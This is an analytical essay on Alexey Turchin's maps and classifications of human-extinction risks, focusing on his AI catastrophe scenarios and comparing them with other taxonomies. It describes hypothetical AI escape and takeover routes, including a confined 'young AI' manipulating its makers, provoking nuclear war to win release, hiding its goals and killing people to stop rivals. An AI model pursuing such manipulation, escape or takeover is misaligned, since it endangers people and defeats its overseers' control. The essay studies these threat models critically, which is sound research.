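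The comparison with the periodic table overstates what Turchin's chart can do. Dmitri Mendeleev could predict unknown elements from the gaps in his table because an element's properties follow from its place. No similar law connects the ways humanity could die out with periods of history, so an empty square on the chart could mean either that everyone has overlooked a danger or that none exists there.

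Turchin also had a reason not to fill every gap. He had offered prizes for ideas about prevention but none for new risks, because he didn't want to make people too creative. He asked readers to send dangerous ideas privately and, if the idea itself might make extinction more likely, to say only that they had one.

The reader who complained that the chart mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation also objected that running out of resources would not kill everyone, and that fascism, though terrible, is not a way for humanity to die out. The reader added that one box seemed to describe a desirable future and that voluntary extinction was missing. Turchin defended including dangerous ideologies on the same grounds he gave for including collapse.

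His defence works for collapse, but almost anything bad makes extinction slightly more likely. Unless he also specified how large the effect had to be, his separate row of "second level risks" could grow without limit.

### How an AI could fail

In July 2015 Turchin posted a separate map of AI failures, *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Most of the map's ideas came from a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's paper on AI and global risk, and two blogs, one by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

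Turchin arranged the failures by how far the AI has developed. He thought an AI that cannot yet improve itself was unlikely to cause extinction, though he could imagine a few ways it might. During takeoff, the AI may use various means to escape from confinement. Once it has taken over the world, the danger lies in its goals, which may be plainly hostile or nearly right but flawed. At a late stage, the AI may also stop for technical or "philosophical" reasons.

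This order matters because each stage gives people a different chance to intervene. Goertzel had argued that an AI would probably acquire bad goals before it began to improve itself. Its makers might then catch it during the short period when it had those goals but could not yet hide them well.

Turchin objected that many goals are harmless on a small scale and deadly on a large one. A thousand paperclips are useful, he wrote, but 10³⁰ of them are an existential risk. At a gram each, they would weigh about 170 times as much as the Earth. As with Hibbard's smiling faces, the AI's goal stays the same throughout, so watching for a change in the goal would not warn its makers. They would have to work out in advance what the goal would lead to.

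The entries on halting are more speculative. One idea, from a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit, is that a sufficiently capable AI could finish any task in a finite time and would then have nothing left to do. Turchin's favourite idea was that no one can work out what they ought to do from facts alone. Pain, instincts and emotions get people past this difficulty, but an AI that could rewrite its own code might conclude that its goals were arbitrary and erase them.

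The last step is the weak point, because an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, and deleting them would usually be a very poor way to achieve them. A reader pointed out that a halt could itself be a disaster if a friendly AI controlled all the robots, much as in Baum's case of a society that can no longer keep particles in the stratosphere.

Later that month Turchin added a companion, *AGI safety solutions map*. He started from a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which divided proposals for safe AI into social, external and internal constraints. He added three categories, including the use of one AI to make another safe, and separated simple solutions from complex ones. He counted a solution as simple if people already know what to do. His example was not to create any AI, although getting everyone to comply would be very hard.

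### The map of countermeasures

Turchin's most ambitious map covers every kind of extinction risk and everything people might do about it. He borrowed its form from nuclear safety engineering, where a backup plan takes over when the main one fails. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive it in places such as bunkers, submarines and remote islands. Plan C is to leave information about humanity for a later civilisation, which might bring people back. Plan D collects improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help. The map also lists "bad plans" that would make things worse, such as depopulation and a ban on research into extinction.

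In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) offered LessWrong readers 50 dollars for each new idea that his map had missed, up to a total of 500 dollars. One reader won two awards, one for reducing conflict and the other for improving translation and the world's English. The reader then offered to give one back, because a single global culture might leave all of humanity vulnerable to the same failure. Turchin paid the prizes with money he had earned by selling art, and he soon noticed a conflict of interest. He wanted to accept every good idea for the map, but he had to pay for each one and had already spent twice his budget.

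The contest was worth the money. In his 2018 article on prevention, Turchin wrote that he had considered about 100 ideas for the map and had added 21 through LessWrong and other social networks. Most of the 21 concern decentralised monitoring, in which citizens, professionals and local authorities watch for dangers without a central power. The idea of treating this as a separate branch of Plan A also came up during the contest.

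One reader thought the whole design was wrong and that Turchin should start from common faults in human systems, such as arms races and the overuse of shared resources, instead of listing risks and plans that people already found interesting. Turchin welcomed this as the first suggestion for a map on completely different principles, but he couldn't see how to fix such faults without controlling most of the world. The reader found that idea extremely dangerous. Nearly all of Turchin's Plan A depends on some form of global control, so the disagreement concerns the plan itself as well as the map's layout.

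The map's columns are stages. People first study the risk and make plans, then raise money and build support. Defence with existing technology follows between 2025 and 2050, and defence with advanced technology between 2050 and 2100. The last stage is "indestructibility", when the chance of a global catastrophe is almost zero.

In the version by Turchin (2017), in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, the row for Friendly AI goes through these stages as follows:

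1. Researchers study the theory of Friendly AI, raise funds and try to slow other AI projects.
2. They complete a solid theory, including an account of human values and a full list of ways to build such an AI.
3. They work on practical AI, test ways of giving it human values and spread the theory to all developers.
4. A superintelligence takes off quickly, becomes the dominant force on Earth and ends existential risks, along with suffering and involuntary death.

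The row ends in what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

The weakest part of this plan is the order of its second and third stages. By 2022 companies were already training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, although nobody had a solid theory of human values. Developers who can sell an AI before the theory is ready have little reason to wait for it.

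AI also appears in a row labeled "Create AI soon (bad plan?)", and a nearby box contains an argument for developing technology fast to shorten the dangerous period. A box among the bad plans, on choosing how to die out, lists an unfriendly AI as preferable to a pandemic because the AI might preserve some memory of humanity and some human values.

A grid also makes it hard to place an idea that is good in one respect and terrible in another. Turchin's world takeover category includes, with a question mark, a small catastrophe that would unite humanity, while his bad plans include a small catastrophe to prevent a larger one. These proposals are nearly the same, and a reader's opinion of the idea could depend on which entry they find first.

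### What changed by 2018

The 2018 article simplified the map and moved several approaches to other plans. The table compares it with *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, which Turchin wrote after the summer 2015 contest. Some of the moves already appear on the 2017 map.

| Approach | Earlier place and chance of success | Place in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International control | Plan A, 10% | Plan A |
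| Decentralised monitoring | Plan A, 10% | Plan A |
| Friendly AI | Plan A, 10% | Plan A, under "world takeover" |
| Greater resilience | Plan A, 1% | Plan B |
| Space colonies | Plan A, 1% | Plan B |
| Shelters | Plan B, 1% | Plan B |
| Traces for a later civilisation | Plan C, 0.001% | Plan C |

Moving resilience and space colonies makes the plans clearer, because both do more to help people survive a catastrophe than to prevent one. Turchin also moved Friendly AI, placing it beside a world government established by war, because an AI that could stop every other danger would first have to take power over everyone who might cause one.

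He also admitted that the argument was circular, since the best tool for preventing extinction was also the greatest risk. The AI would have to be military at some stage. Because a failed superintelligence would not let people build another, the first attempt would have to work, which he thought very unlikely.

Turchin's preferred path therefore begins with public awareness, international cooperation and decentralised monitoring. These would lead to a much stronger United Nations based on world democracy. An "AI Nanny", a term he took from Goertzel, would later help the UN by watching for global risks. Turchin's version would be a narrow AI that does not improve itself or become superintelligent.

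This plan is safer than building a superintelligence and hoping that it is friendly, but it leaves the hardest work to people. A limited AI might be able to spot a secret project, but people would still have to stop it, perhaps inside a powerful country that had not agreed to inspections. The surveillance would also be very useful to a tyrant. Turchin recognised that danger and warned that rivals for control of the Earth could start a world war. He also conceded that no one exists to carry out the plan, because it describes what humanity could do if it were united.

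The backup plans help least with AI, which Turchin called the biggest extinction risk. A colony on Mars could survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but a hostile AI could reach the colony through communication lines. Bunkers help only against a small range of disasters. The map has several lines of defence against most other dangers, but its defence against AI depends almost entirely on Plan A.

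The article also proposed choosing between plans by considering each one's chance of success, which other plans it would rule out, and whether it could itself cause a catastrophe. Giving up advanced technology, for example, would prevent people from settling in space. But Turchin gave numbers only for the chance of success: 10 per cent for some version of Plan A, 1 per cent for Plan B and less than 0.01 per cent for Plan C. Without numbers for the other two criteria, nobody can use the method to show that one plan is better than another.

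These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If three approaches each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 27 per cent of the time. Turchin may have come to think that the approaches would fail together, or he may have meant 10 per cent for each version of Plan A, but he didn't explain the change. In the earlier text he had also hoped that the best plan would cut a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe to about 5 per cent, whereas a plan that works one time in ten would cut it only to 45 per cent.

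### Where the percentages came from

The probabilities on the typology had the same weakness. When a reader asked how Turchin had arrived at the figures for 2030 and 2050, he replied that they were "more or less arbitrary" and were meant only to show that the risks were high and growing, and that the total was around 50 per cent, as other writers had estimated.

He named two of these writers, but neither supports the total. He said that the philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 per cent in 200 years, but Leslie's figure in *The End of the World* (1996) was for 500 years. At a constant rate, that is about 7 per cent a century, compared with 16 per cent on Turchin's version. The astronomer Martin Rees gave odds of fifty-fifty for this century, but he meant the survival of our present civilisation, not of the species. Turchin repeated the mistake about Rees in 2018. His total therefore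 rests partly on the confusion between collapse and extinction that the other reader had complained about.

Fixing the total in advance causes another problem. If the figures must add up to 50 per cent, they show only how Turchin divided his concern among the risks. The map is meant to help people find new risks, but adding one would mean lowering the figures for the others, so the total would stay the same however many he found.

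He argued in defence that extinction is a unique event that would leave no observers, so its probability can show only how we weigh one scenario against another. That is why nobody can check the figures against a record of past extinctions, but some figures can still be better than others. People can estimate how often asteroids strike, or how often nuclear weapons have nearly gone off by accident, and revise those estimates when they learn more. *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks* at least gives reasons for its figures, such as humanity's poor record of uniting.

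Other work on the subject faces the same difficulty. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, covers the causes that academic writers consider plausible, but it can report expert judgements of likelihood only for the causes that experts have assessed.

A chart without defensible numbers can still be a good checklist. The contest is the best evidence, because readers saw that the map of countermeasures relied too much on central control and supplied much of a missing branch. Such a chart can also show that one measure covers many risks, or that a frightening risk has almost no measure against it, but it can't show how to divide a budget. Even the order of its entries is a judgement about probability and deserves the same suspicion as the percentages.

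### A colour in place of a number

Turchin later tried to do without exact figures. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017), which he wrote with David Denkenberger, proposed a six-colour scale modelled on the Torino scale that astronomers use for dangerous asteroids. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted ordinary people and politicians to be able to compare an asteroid with an AI as easily as they compare two hurricanes.

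They argued that a single percentage doesn't show when the danger will arrive, whether people can prevent it, or how it depends on other dangers. They therefore used a fixed period of 100 years and very wide intervals. They also matched each colour with a level of action from a classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Example |
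| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Loss of control over AI |
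| Purple | Imminent | An economy organised for war against the risk | The brink of a third world war |

The scale partly addresses the complaint about mixing extinction with lesser disasters. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that any global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least a billion people, has at least a 1 per cent chance of leading to extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A collapse that is 10 per cent likely this century would therefore add 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction.

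This puts numbers on the "second level risks", though they are again guesses. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance of extinction after a severe nuclear winter at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That is at least a hundred times lower than their minimum. They could answer that a war might also start a chain of other disasters, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

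The wide intervals work well for risks in the middle of a band, but not for those near a border. Turchin and Denkenberger say that an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth calls for nearly the same response as one with a 25 per cent chance. On their scale, however, a 5 per cent extinction risk would be orange, which is matched with a Manhattan Project, and a 25 per cent risk would be red, which is matched with rationing.

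The scale departs furthest from probabilities in its rating of AI. Announcing the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, but that the necessary level of action is known. Experts could therefore agree to rate AI red without agreeing on that probability.

Governments are supposed to use the colour red to decide how much to do about AI, but the colour itself comes from a judgement about how much to do, so a politician who doubts that judgement learns nothing from it. People can often act without a precise estimate. A driver who hears a strange noise from the brakes should stop whether the chance of failure is 5 or 50 per cent, though drivers have a rough idea of how brakes fail and what they would lose by stopping. The actions also fit AI badly, since it is hard to see how population control would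 stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Another chart in the paper shows both the probability and the size of each catastrophe. It puts AI with the wrong goals in the row for 1 to 10 per cent in a century. By probability alone this would be orange, but the chart places it among the disasters that destroy all life on Earth, not only humanity. This chart is more informative than a single colour because a sceptic can see whether to dispute the catastrophe's probability or its severity. One forum reader preferred it for much the same reason, and thought that even a curious layman might find the six colours too simple.

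Turchin and Denkenberger did not colour any current risk purple. They wrote that AI would deserve that colour if people could be sure that strong AI would arrive within 100 years and would probably be harmful. The first condition is much easier to accept now than in 2017, so the choice between red and purple depends mainly on the second.

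## The 2018 classification of AI catastrophes

AI appears on the colour scale as a single danger with one colour. Turchin and Denkenberger divided it into many dangers in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *AI & Society* in May 2018. The article is the fullest account in English of the ideas about AI that Turchin began developing in his 2008 book, although it doesn't cite the book.

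The 2018 classification counts an outcome as catastrophic if it ends either humanity or civilisation, so it covers more than Turchin's original "global catastrophe". It states that it excludes other existential risks, but some of its scenarios are risks of that kind. For example, an AI that made everyone happy, docile and much alike would end neither humanity nor civilisation.

### Power and agency

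Like the July 2015 map of AI failures, the article sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, because different kinds dominate at different levels. A program that can't improve itself does harm mainly through the people who use it and the machines it reaches, while an AI in the middle of takeoff is dangerous because it has enemies. If AI grows more capable over time, the level of a scenario also gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare for it.

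The other axis is agency, meaning whose mistake or choice causes the disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger started from the writer Phil Torres's distinction between "errors" and "terrors". They added disasters caused by people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as company owners who put profit before safety, and disasters that nobody chooses, such as those that result from an arms race. This axis is meant to show where to aim prevention. Better training might stop an operator from giving a robot army the wrong command, but restraining one participant in an arms race would not stop the race.

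Together the axes make a chart of 80 squares, and about a third of them are filled. The squares for human error are empty from human-level AI upwards. This is odd, since giving a powerful AI a bad goal is a human error. The chart places such cases under the relationship between the AI and its makers, so a reader who looked only at the human columns might think that people stop being responsible once the AI is clever enough.

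The article bases its dates on a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061. The order of the levels has held up better than the dates, but the line between narrow AI, which works well only in a limited domain, and self-improving AI has blurred. Large language models have very broad abilities, and companies use them to help build their successors, so there may be no clear moment when an AI starts to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger give one paragraph to the article's closest match to these models, "prosaic AI", which is the researcher Paul Christiano's term for powerful AI built from existing techniques.

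### Before an AI improves itself

Turchin and Denkenberger thought that other writers had neglected the dangers of narrow AI. In one of their scenarios, a state builds a computer virus with some AI in it to attack an enemy's infrastructure. The virus reads people's email and writes messages that look like part of a normal conversation, perhaps announcing a new version of a shared document. It adapts to many kinds of hardware, spreads beyond the target country, and attacks cars, aircraft, factories and power stations around the world. Survivors then have to live without electricity, transport or industrial farming.

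Language models can now write such messages, so that step is no longer speculative. It is much harder to see how the virus could reach everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that an attack on only one kind of system would not cause extinction. They think extinction would require either many viruses at once or a single one that could affect almost all computers, designed in either case to do as much damage as possible. They also accept that antivirus companies could prepare if such viruses improved gradually. Even a surprise attack would probably miss farmers who use no computers.

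A stranger scenario begins with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A future version could keep its earnings in cryptocurrency and pay people to install it on other computers or add new abilities. It could then improve without being intelligent itself, because the people it paid would do the thinking. In the supposed catastrophe, the system eventually pays for work that makes humans unnecessary, but Turchin and Denkenberger don't explain how it would then come to kill people.

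In the slowest scenario, AI-made entertainment, perhaps combined with drugs or brain stimulation, becomes so attractive that people withdraw from normal life and have few children, and the population declines without any attack. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that changes of this kind could make humans something like an endangered species in about a hundred years. That seems too fast, because even if each generation were half the size of the last, births would fall by about 90 per cent in a century, which would still leave some 13 million a year. Families that resisted the entertainment would also make up a growing share of the population.

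### During takeoff

The article's main new idea is the "young AI", which is slightly more capable than people and already improving itself. It has little time, because its owners may switch it off or a rival may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger think this pressure would shape its behaviour more than its final goal would. At this stage, an AI with the goal of making paperclips would act almost the same as one with the goal of helping people, so observing an AI's behaviour would reveal little about its goal.

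A young AI that its makers still confine can affect the world mainly through what it tells them. It might provoke a nuclear war so that they would release it to help them win, or invent a danger and offer to prevent it. Its advice can also kill people even if it has no plan to escape. Turchin and Denkenberger take an example from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which people ask a machine how to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Anyone who checked them one at a time would approve both, because each is safe alone, but they activate two genes that are dangerous in combination.

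After escaping, the AI faces threats from other AIs as well as from people. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build AGI, and assume that they will all succeed at regular intervals within two years of one another. The second AI would then arrive about seven days after the first, which may be too soon for the first to have secured its position. The first AI might start a nuclear war or release a simple biological weapon, because killing everyone would stop all the other teams at once.

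The gap is seven days only if all 100 teams are serious competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger write elsewhere in the article that there are around ten main players, and if only those mattered, the gap would be 73 days. A bigger difficulty is that a young AI would probably depend on power stations and computers that people maintain. It would need its own energy supply and robots before it could kill them and survive. But Turchin and Denkenberger also think that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could take over without killing anyone. The scenario therefore requires an AI that can survive without people but is not strong enough to subdue them.

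### After takeover

An AI that rules the world could destroy humanity through indifference. In one scenario, it moves its work into space and leaves a guard behind to stop people from building a rival. Life on Earth goes on much as before until the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and blocks the planet's sunlight. Even if it never does this, the guard may stop people from using AI against an engineered pandemic. Turchin and Denkenberger consider such neglect more plausible than some earlier writers did. They think an AI could have many reasons to keep people alive, so it is less likely to kill them just for their atoms.

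Two AIs with good intentions could still go to war. If one cared only about people and the other about every living thing on Earth, the second might regard the first as evil. People would probably be fine under either AI, but they might not survive a war between the two.

In the last group of scenarios, people have come to depend on an AI for infrastructure, brain implants and protection from other AIs. The AI then stops, and so does everything it runs, although some of its military drones may carry on without supervision. It might stop because it fails to restart after rewriting its own code, or it might halt for philosophical reasons. For example, if it decided that the universe already contained an infinite amount of good, it might conclude that nothing it did could change the total.

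Turchin and Denkenberger call late halting unlikely, and one of their arguments for taking it seriously is mistaken. They cite Alan Turing's work on the halting problem as showing that nobody can predict when a program will stop without running it. Turing proved only that no single method can correctly determine whether every program will stop, and engineers can still prove that many particular programs will stop or never stop.

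The article puts the total at "several dozen" scenarios and concludes that no single solution could cover them all. The number of scenarios alone doesn't support this conclusion, because one measure can prevent many disasters. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, if it worked, would remove almost every scenario involving AI at or above human level. The individual cases are better evidence. Making an AI do what its owners want doesn't protect people if those owners are a doomsday cult, and a ban would leave people without AI's help against other dangers.

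### What changed from the early works

The table below compares the article with *Is SETI dangerous?* and with the papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that Turchin translated. It does not cover the book's AI chapter.

| Idea | In the early works | In 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hostile program from space | It destroys the people who run it | Kept, but its victim is now humanity's own superintelligence |
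| An AI that fills space with smiling faces | A warning about badly chosen goals | Kept |
| An uploaded person who gains control of the world | A separate existential risk | Dropped; the worry is now that uploads may not be conscious |
| Computer viruses with narrow AI | Absent | Added |
| War between two benevolent AIs | Absent | Added |
| A ruling AI that halts | Absent | Added, after appearing on the July 2015 map |

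Turchin returned to the period of conflict during takeoff in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter he wrote with Denkenberger. They list the enemies an ambitious AI would face: its creators, states, rival teams, other AIs, and enemies that may not exist, such as aliens. Since the AI could never rule out the last of these, it might keep arming forever and never return to its original goal. They compare this with the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on its military instead of on the workers it was supposed to serve. They define militarisation to include any means of killing opponents or changing their will without negotiation, and their examples of an AI's tactics include telephoning rival researchers late at night to intimidate them. Such a broad definition makes the claim that every ambitious AI would militarise more plausible but less alarming. The more serious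 danger is a war between AIs of similar strength, which could begin within minutes, like the "flash crash" on the American stock market in 2010. They suggest creating many AIs that balance one another as one peaceful alternative, but this could produce the same rivalry they are trying to prevent.

### Does a long list make catastrophe likely?

If any one of several dozen routes is enough to cause a catastrophe, the total risk must be at least as high as the risk from the most likely route. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this disjunctive model with a conjunctive one, in which several conditions must all hold, as in a multi-factor scenario. Its example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of existential risk from power-seeking AI.

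The gap between the total probability and that of the most likely route depends on how the routes are connected. Turchin and Denkenberger left even the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work, so the figures in this table are invented. Every row has ten routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening.

| How the ten routes are connected | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- |
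| They are independent | 40% |
| All need a premise that is 50% likely, and each is then 10% likely | 33% |
| All need a premise that is 10% likely, and each is then 50% likely | 10% |
| They always happen together | 5% |

In the first row, the chance of avoiding all ten routes is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. In the second, if the premise is true and the routes are then independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 65 per cent, but the premise has only a 50 per cent chance of being true. Ten more routes of the same kind would raise the first row's figure to 64 per cent and leave the third row's at 10 per cent. A long list is therefore weak evidence until someone has worked out how much its entries overlap.

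Many entries in the 2018 article overlap. Most of the scenarios from takeoff onwards require an AI that improves itself and escapes control, so anyone who thinks this impossible can reject them together. Paperclips, smiles and deliberate cruelty are different goals that the same ruling AI might have, so adding another goal mostly divides up the chance of a bad takeover instead of increasing it. The late halt happens only if the AI takes over, leaves people alive, becomes indispensable to them and then fails. The narrow AI scenarios probably add more to the total risk than any of these, since they could happen even if no AI ever improved itself.

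Some routes may also lead into one another. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over people and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had slowly gained a lot of power might later find a way to gain far more. A forecaster who added the probabilities of the four routes would count that scenario twice.

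Even without probabilities, a list of scenarios answers the common objection that a particular takeover story is far-fetched, because refuting one story does not refute the others. Similarly, if an analyst multiplies the chances of six steps and gets a low figure, this conjunctive estimate covers only disasters that go through those six steps.

### Other ways of sorting the dangers

Kaj Sotala developed his scenarios further in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), which appeared in the same book as the chapter on military AI. He examines how an AI could become powerful and free enough to cause a catastrophe. Two works from September 2025 take different approaches. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify futures by who, if anyone, intends to kill. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for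 Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) labels six commonly discussed risks on each of seven dimensions.

| Work | Sorts by | Smallest disaster it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | The AI's power and whose agency is involved | The end of civilisation |
| Sotala | How an AI gains power and autonomy | About 10 million deaths |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Whether anyone intends to kill, and who | The death of almost everyone |
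| Chin | Seven dimensions, including intent and the number of agents | Several million deaths or severe disruption of the world order |

Suppose a doomsday cult uses a narrow AI to design several deadly germs and releases them. Turchin and Denkenberger would place this at a low level of AI power, under human terror, which suggests that it could happen soon and that someone should monitor cults. Critch and Tsimerman would classify it as intentional killing by individuals, whatever the AI's abilities. Chin would treat it as deliberate misuse and recommend measures such as checking who a company's customers are. The scenario hardly fits Sotala's scheme, because the AI never acts on its own.

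In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) aims to show that the usual story, in which one superintelligence escapes and conquers the world, is only one possibility. Sotala explains that an AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything, and may need only one "crucial capability", such as manipulating people, breaking into computers or making biological weapons. Its owners could release it to make money, so it may not have to escape. It could even be in charge while officially confined, if it advised a company so well that no employee dared to disagree.

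One of his scenarios shows why an AI might attack before it is ready. Several groups build AIs that don't share human values and are not yet very capable. Each AI suspects that another may soon become stronger. An attack now would probably fail, but waiting would make its chances worse. So it and others attack, killing a great many people before anyone can contain them. A safety plan that assumes an AI will behave well until it is sure of winning would not account for this scenario.

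Sotala's scheme easily generates many possibilities, which is another reason not to read much into their number. Two levels of advantage, four sources of power, three ways of becoming autonomous and a choice between one AI and several already give 48 combinations. None of his five dimensions covers the AI's goals, so a machine designed to maximize smiles and one built to be cruel can fall under the same combination.

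Critch and Tsimerman use only five categories: unintentional killing, and intentional killing by states, other institutions, individuals or AI. In their example of unintentional killing, robots gain legal rights and become the majority of workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops, farmland disappears, and most people starve. Sorting catastrophes this way draws attention to who could be deterred or held responsible, which can't be learned from how powerful an AI is.

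Critch and Tsimerman call their categories exhaustive, and every such killing does fit one of them, but only because the categories cover both intentional and unintentional killing. It doesn't follow that anyone has thought of all the ways a state or an AI might kill. It is also hard to decide whether an AI kills intentionally if it knows people will die and doesn't care. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, so their scheme has no place for the scenario of irresistible entertainment.

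Chin mentions the 2018 article's two axes in a review of earlier work, and also traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it replaces human labour, and the consequences are that people lose their autonomy and may be unable to pay for what they need. Since most people want capable AI, Chin concludes that much of the prevention has to come later, in how society uses AI and supports those who lose their jobs, a point that a chart of AI power alone would not show.

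The labels themselves are less helpful. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks have the same label on six of the seven dimensions, and nine of the 42 labels in the summary are "variable". Chin also describes the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", which the paper defines as harm mostly confined to those directly involved. That is a strange description of a pandemic, which would mostly kill people who had no part in making or releasing the germ.

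## Links with the English-language field

Turchin drew heavily on English-language work on extinction, but English-language writers took much less from his book. Translations, citations and personal contact are different kinds of evidence for such links. A translator must have read every sentence of a paper, but may disagree with it. A citation shows that a writer knew of a work and thought it worth naming. Contact shows only that ideas could have passed between two people.

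Similar ideas published at about the same time are much weaker evidence of influence. *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018), by Akop Nazaretyan of the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes a future in which people move most of their activity into virtual reality and civilisation stops developing, then decays. Turchin and Denkenberger published their scenario of irresistible entertainment the same spring. But none of the 42 references in Nazaretyan's paper is to Turchin's work, and the idea could have come independently from watching people play computer games.

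### The papers Turchin translated

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists five English papers that Turchin translated into Russian. Bostrom wrote three of them, one with the physicist Max Tegmark, and Yudkowsky wrote the other two. The page describes Turchin as still working on his book, so he had these translations in time to use them.

Turchin probably got the most from Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, because it came with a reading list as well as an argument. The Russian version, *Угрозы существованию человечества. Анализ сценариев вымирания*, credits Turchin as translator and reproduces all 104 references. They include Vernor Vinge's essay on the technological singularity, two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, Bostrom's estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, and an early version of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. Turchin therefore had a guide to the English-language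 literature on AI as of about 2001.

Turchin translated with some care, keeping difficult English words in brackets and adding short explanations for Russian readers. Bostrom's metaphors were harder to translate. For "shrieks", a class of existential disaster that includes an uploaded mind taking control of the world, Turchin used *skrip*, which is closer to "creak". For "crunches", in which humanity survives but can never develop further, he used a word that means "narrowing", which is less vivid but easier to understand.

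Yudkowsky's paper on AI contains the arguments about takeoff and badly chosen goals. His other paper is about errors of judgement, including the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. This is a useful warning for anyone who writes about multi-factor scenarios, since each added cause makes the story more convincing even though it lowers the probability.

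The remaining two papers concern what people can infer from their own existence. Bostrom's primer on the doomsday argument begins with two urns, one with ten numbered balls and one with a million. Someone picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one, so the probability that the urn is the small one is 99.999 per cent.

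The argument then treats each person as a ball, numbered by order of birth. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone who had put the chance of the smaller total at 5 per cent should raise it to about 98 per cent, because a place this early in the order is a thousand times as likely if the total is small. Critics reply that a person is also more likely to exist in a world with more people. If that is right, this effect exactly cancels the effect of birth order, and the chance stays at 5 per cent.

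Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how often natural processes might destroy whole planets. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, since nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. But if they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years on average.

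Turchin seems to have taken up this kind of reasoning himself. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists two of his own Russian articles under the English titles *Observer Fate* and *Natural Disasters and Anthropic Principle*. In 2015 he still used a similar idea to defend his percentages, saying that extinction would leave no observers.

The translations show what Turchin knew, but not how much of the book comes from it. Counting the book's references would be a better way to find out, and would also show how much he owed to Russian writers. Russian sources were available for some of his ideas. Turchin cited Kurzweil, an American, for the forecast of technological growth used in his typology of extinction risks, although the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had published a similar curve in 2005, as Nazaretyan notes.

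Turchin kept following English research after he began publishing in English himself. In August 2018 he shared an asteroid paper by Seth Baum on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog. Baum warned that even a small asteroid could start a nuclear war if somebody mistook its explosion for an attack. Turchin noted the coincidence that a small asteroid had exploded near an American early-warning station in Greenland days before the paper appeared.

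### Bostrom's foreword

Bostrom's foreword is the best evidence of direct contact around the time of the book. He was already well known for his work on extinction, so the foreword was a real endorsement. It doesn't show that he took any ideas from the book or had read all of it in Russian. Turchin had translated three of his papers, and Bostrom may have written the short foreword to return the favour.

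The invitation may also have come from the editors of the series, "Dialogues about the Future", rather than from Turchin. Medvedev (2009), in *Технологические перспективы* ("Technological Prospects"), reviewed another book from the series, edited by Valeria Pride and Andrey Korotayev. The Future of Humanity Institute's catalogue lists Pride, a leading Russian transhumanist, as an editor of Turchin's series under the spelling "V. Prajd". The book Medvedev reviewed included articles by British scholars that had just come out in Oxford and had never appeared in Russian. The series therefore had its own links with Oxford, and Turchin may have benefited from them.

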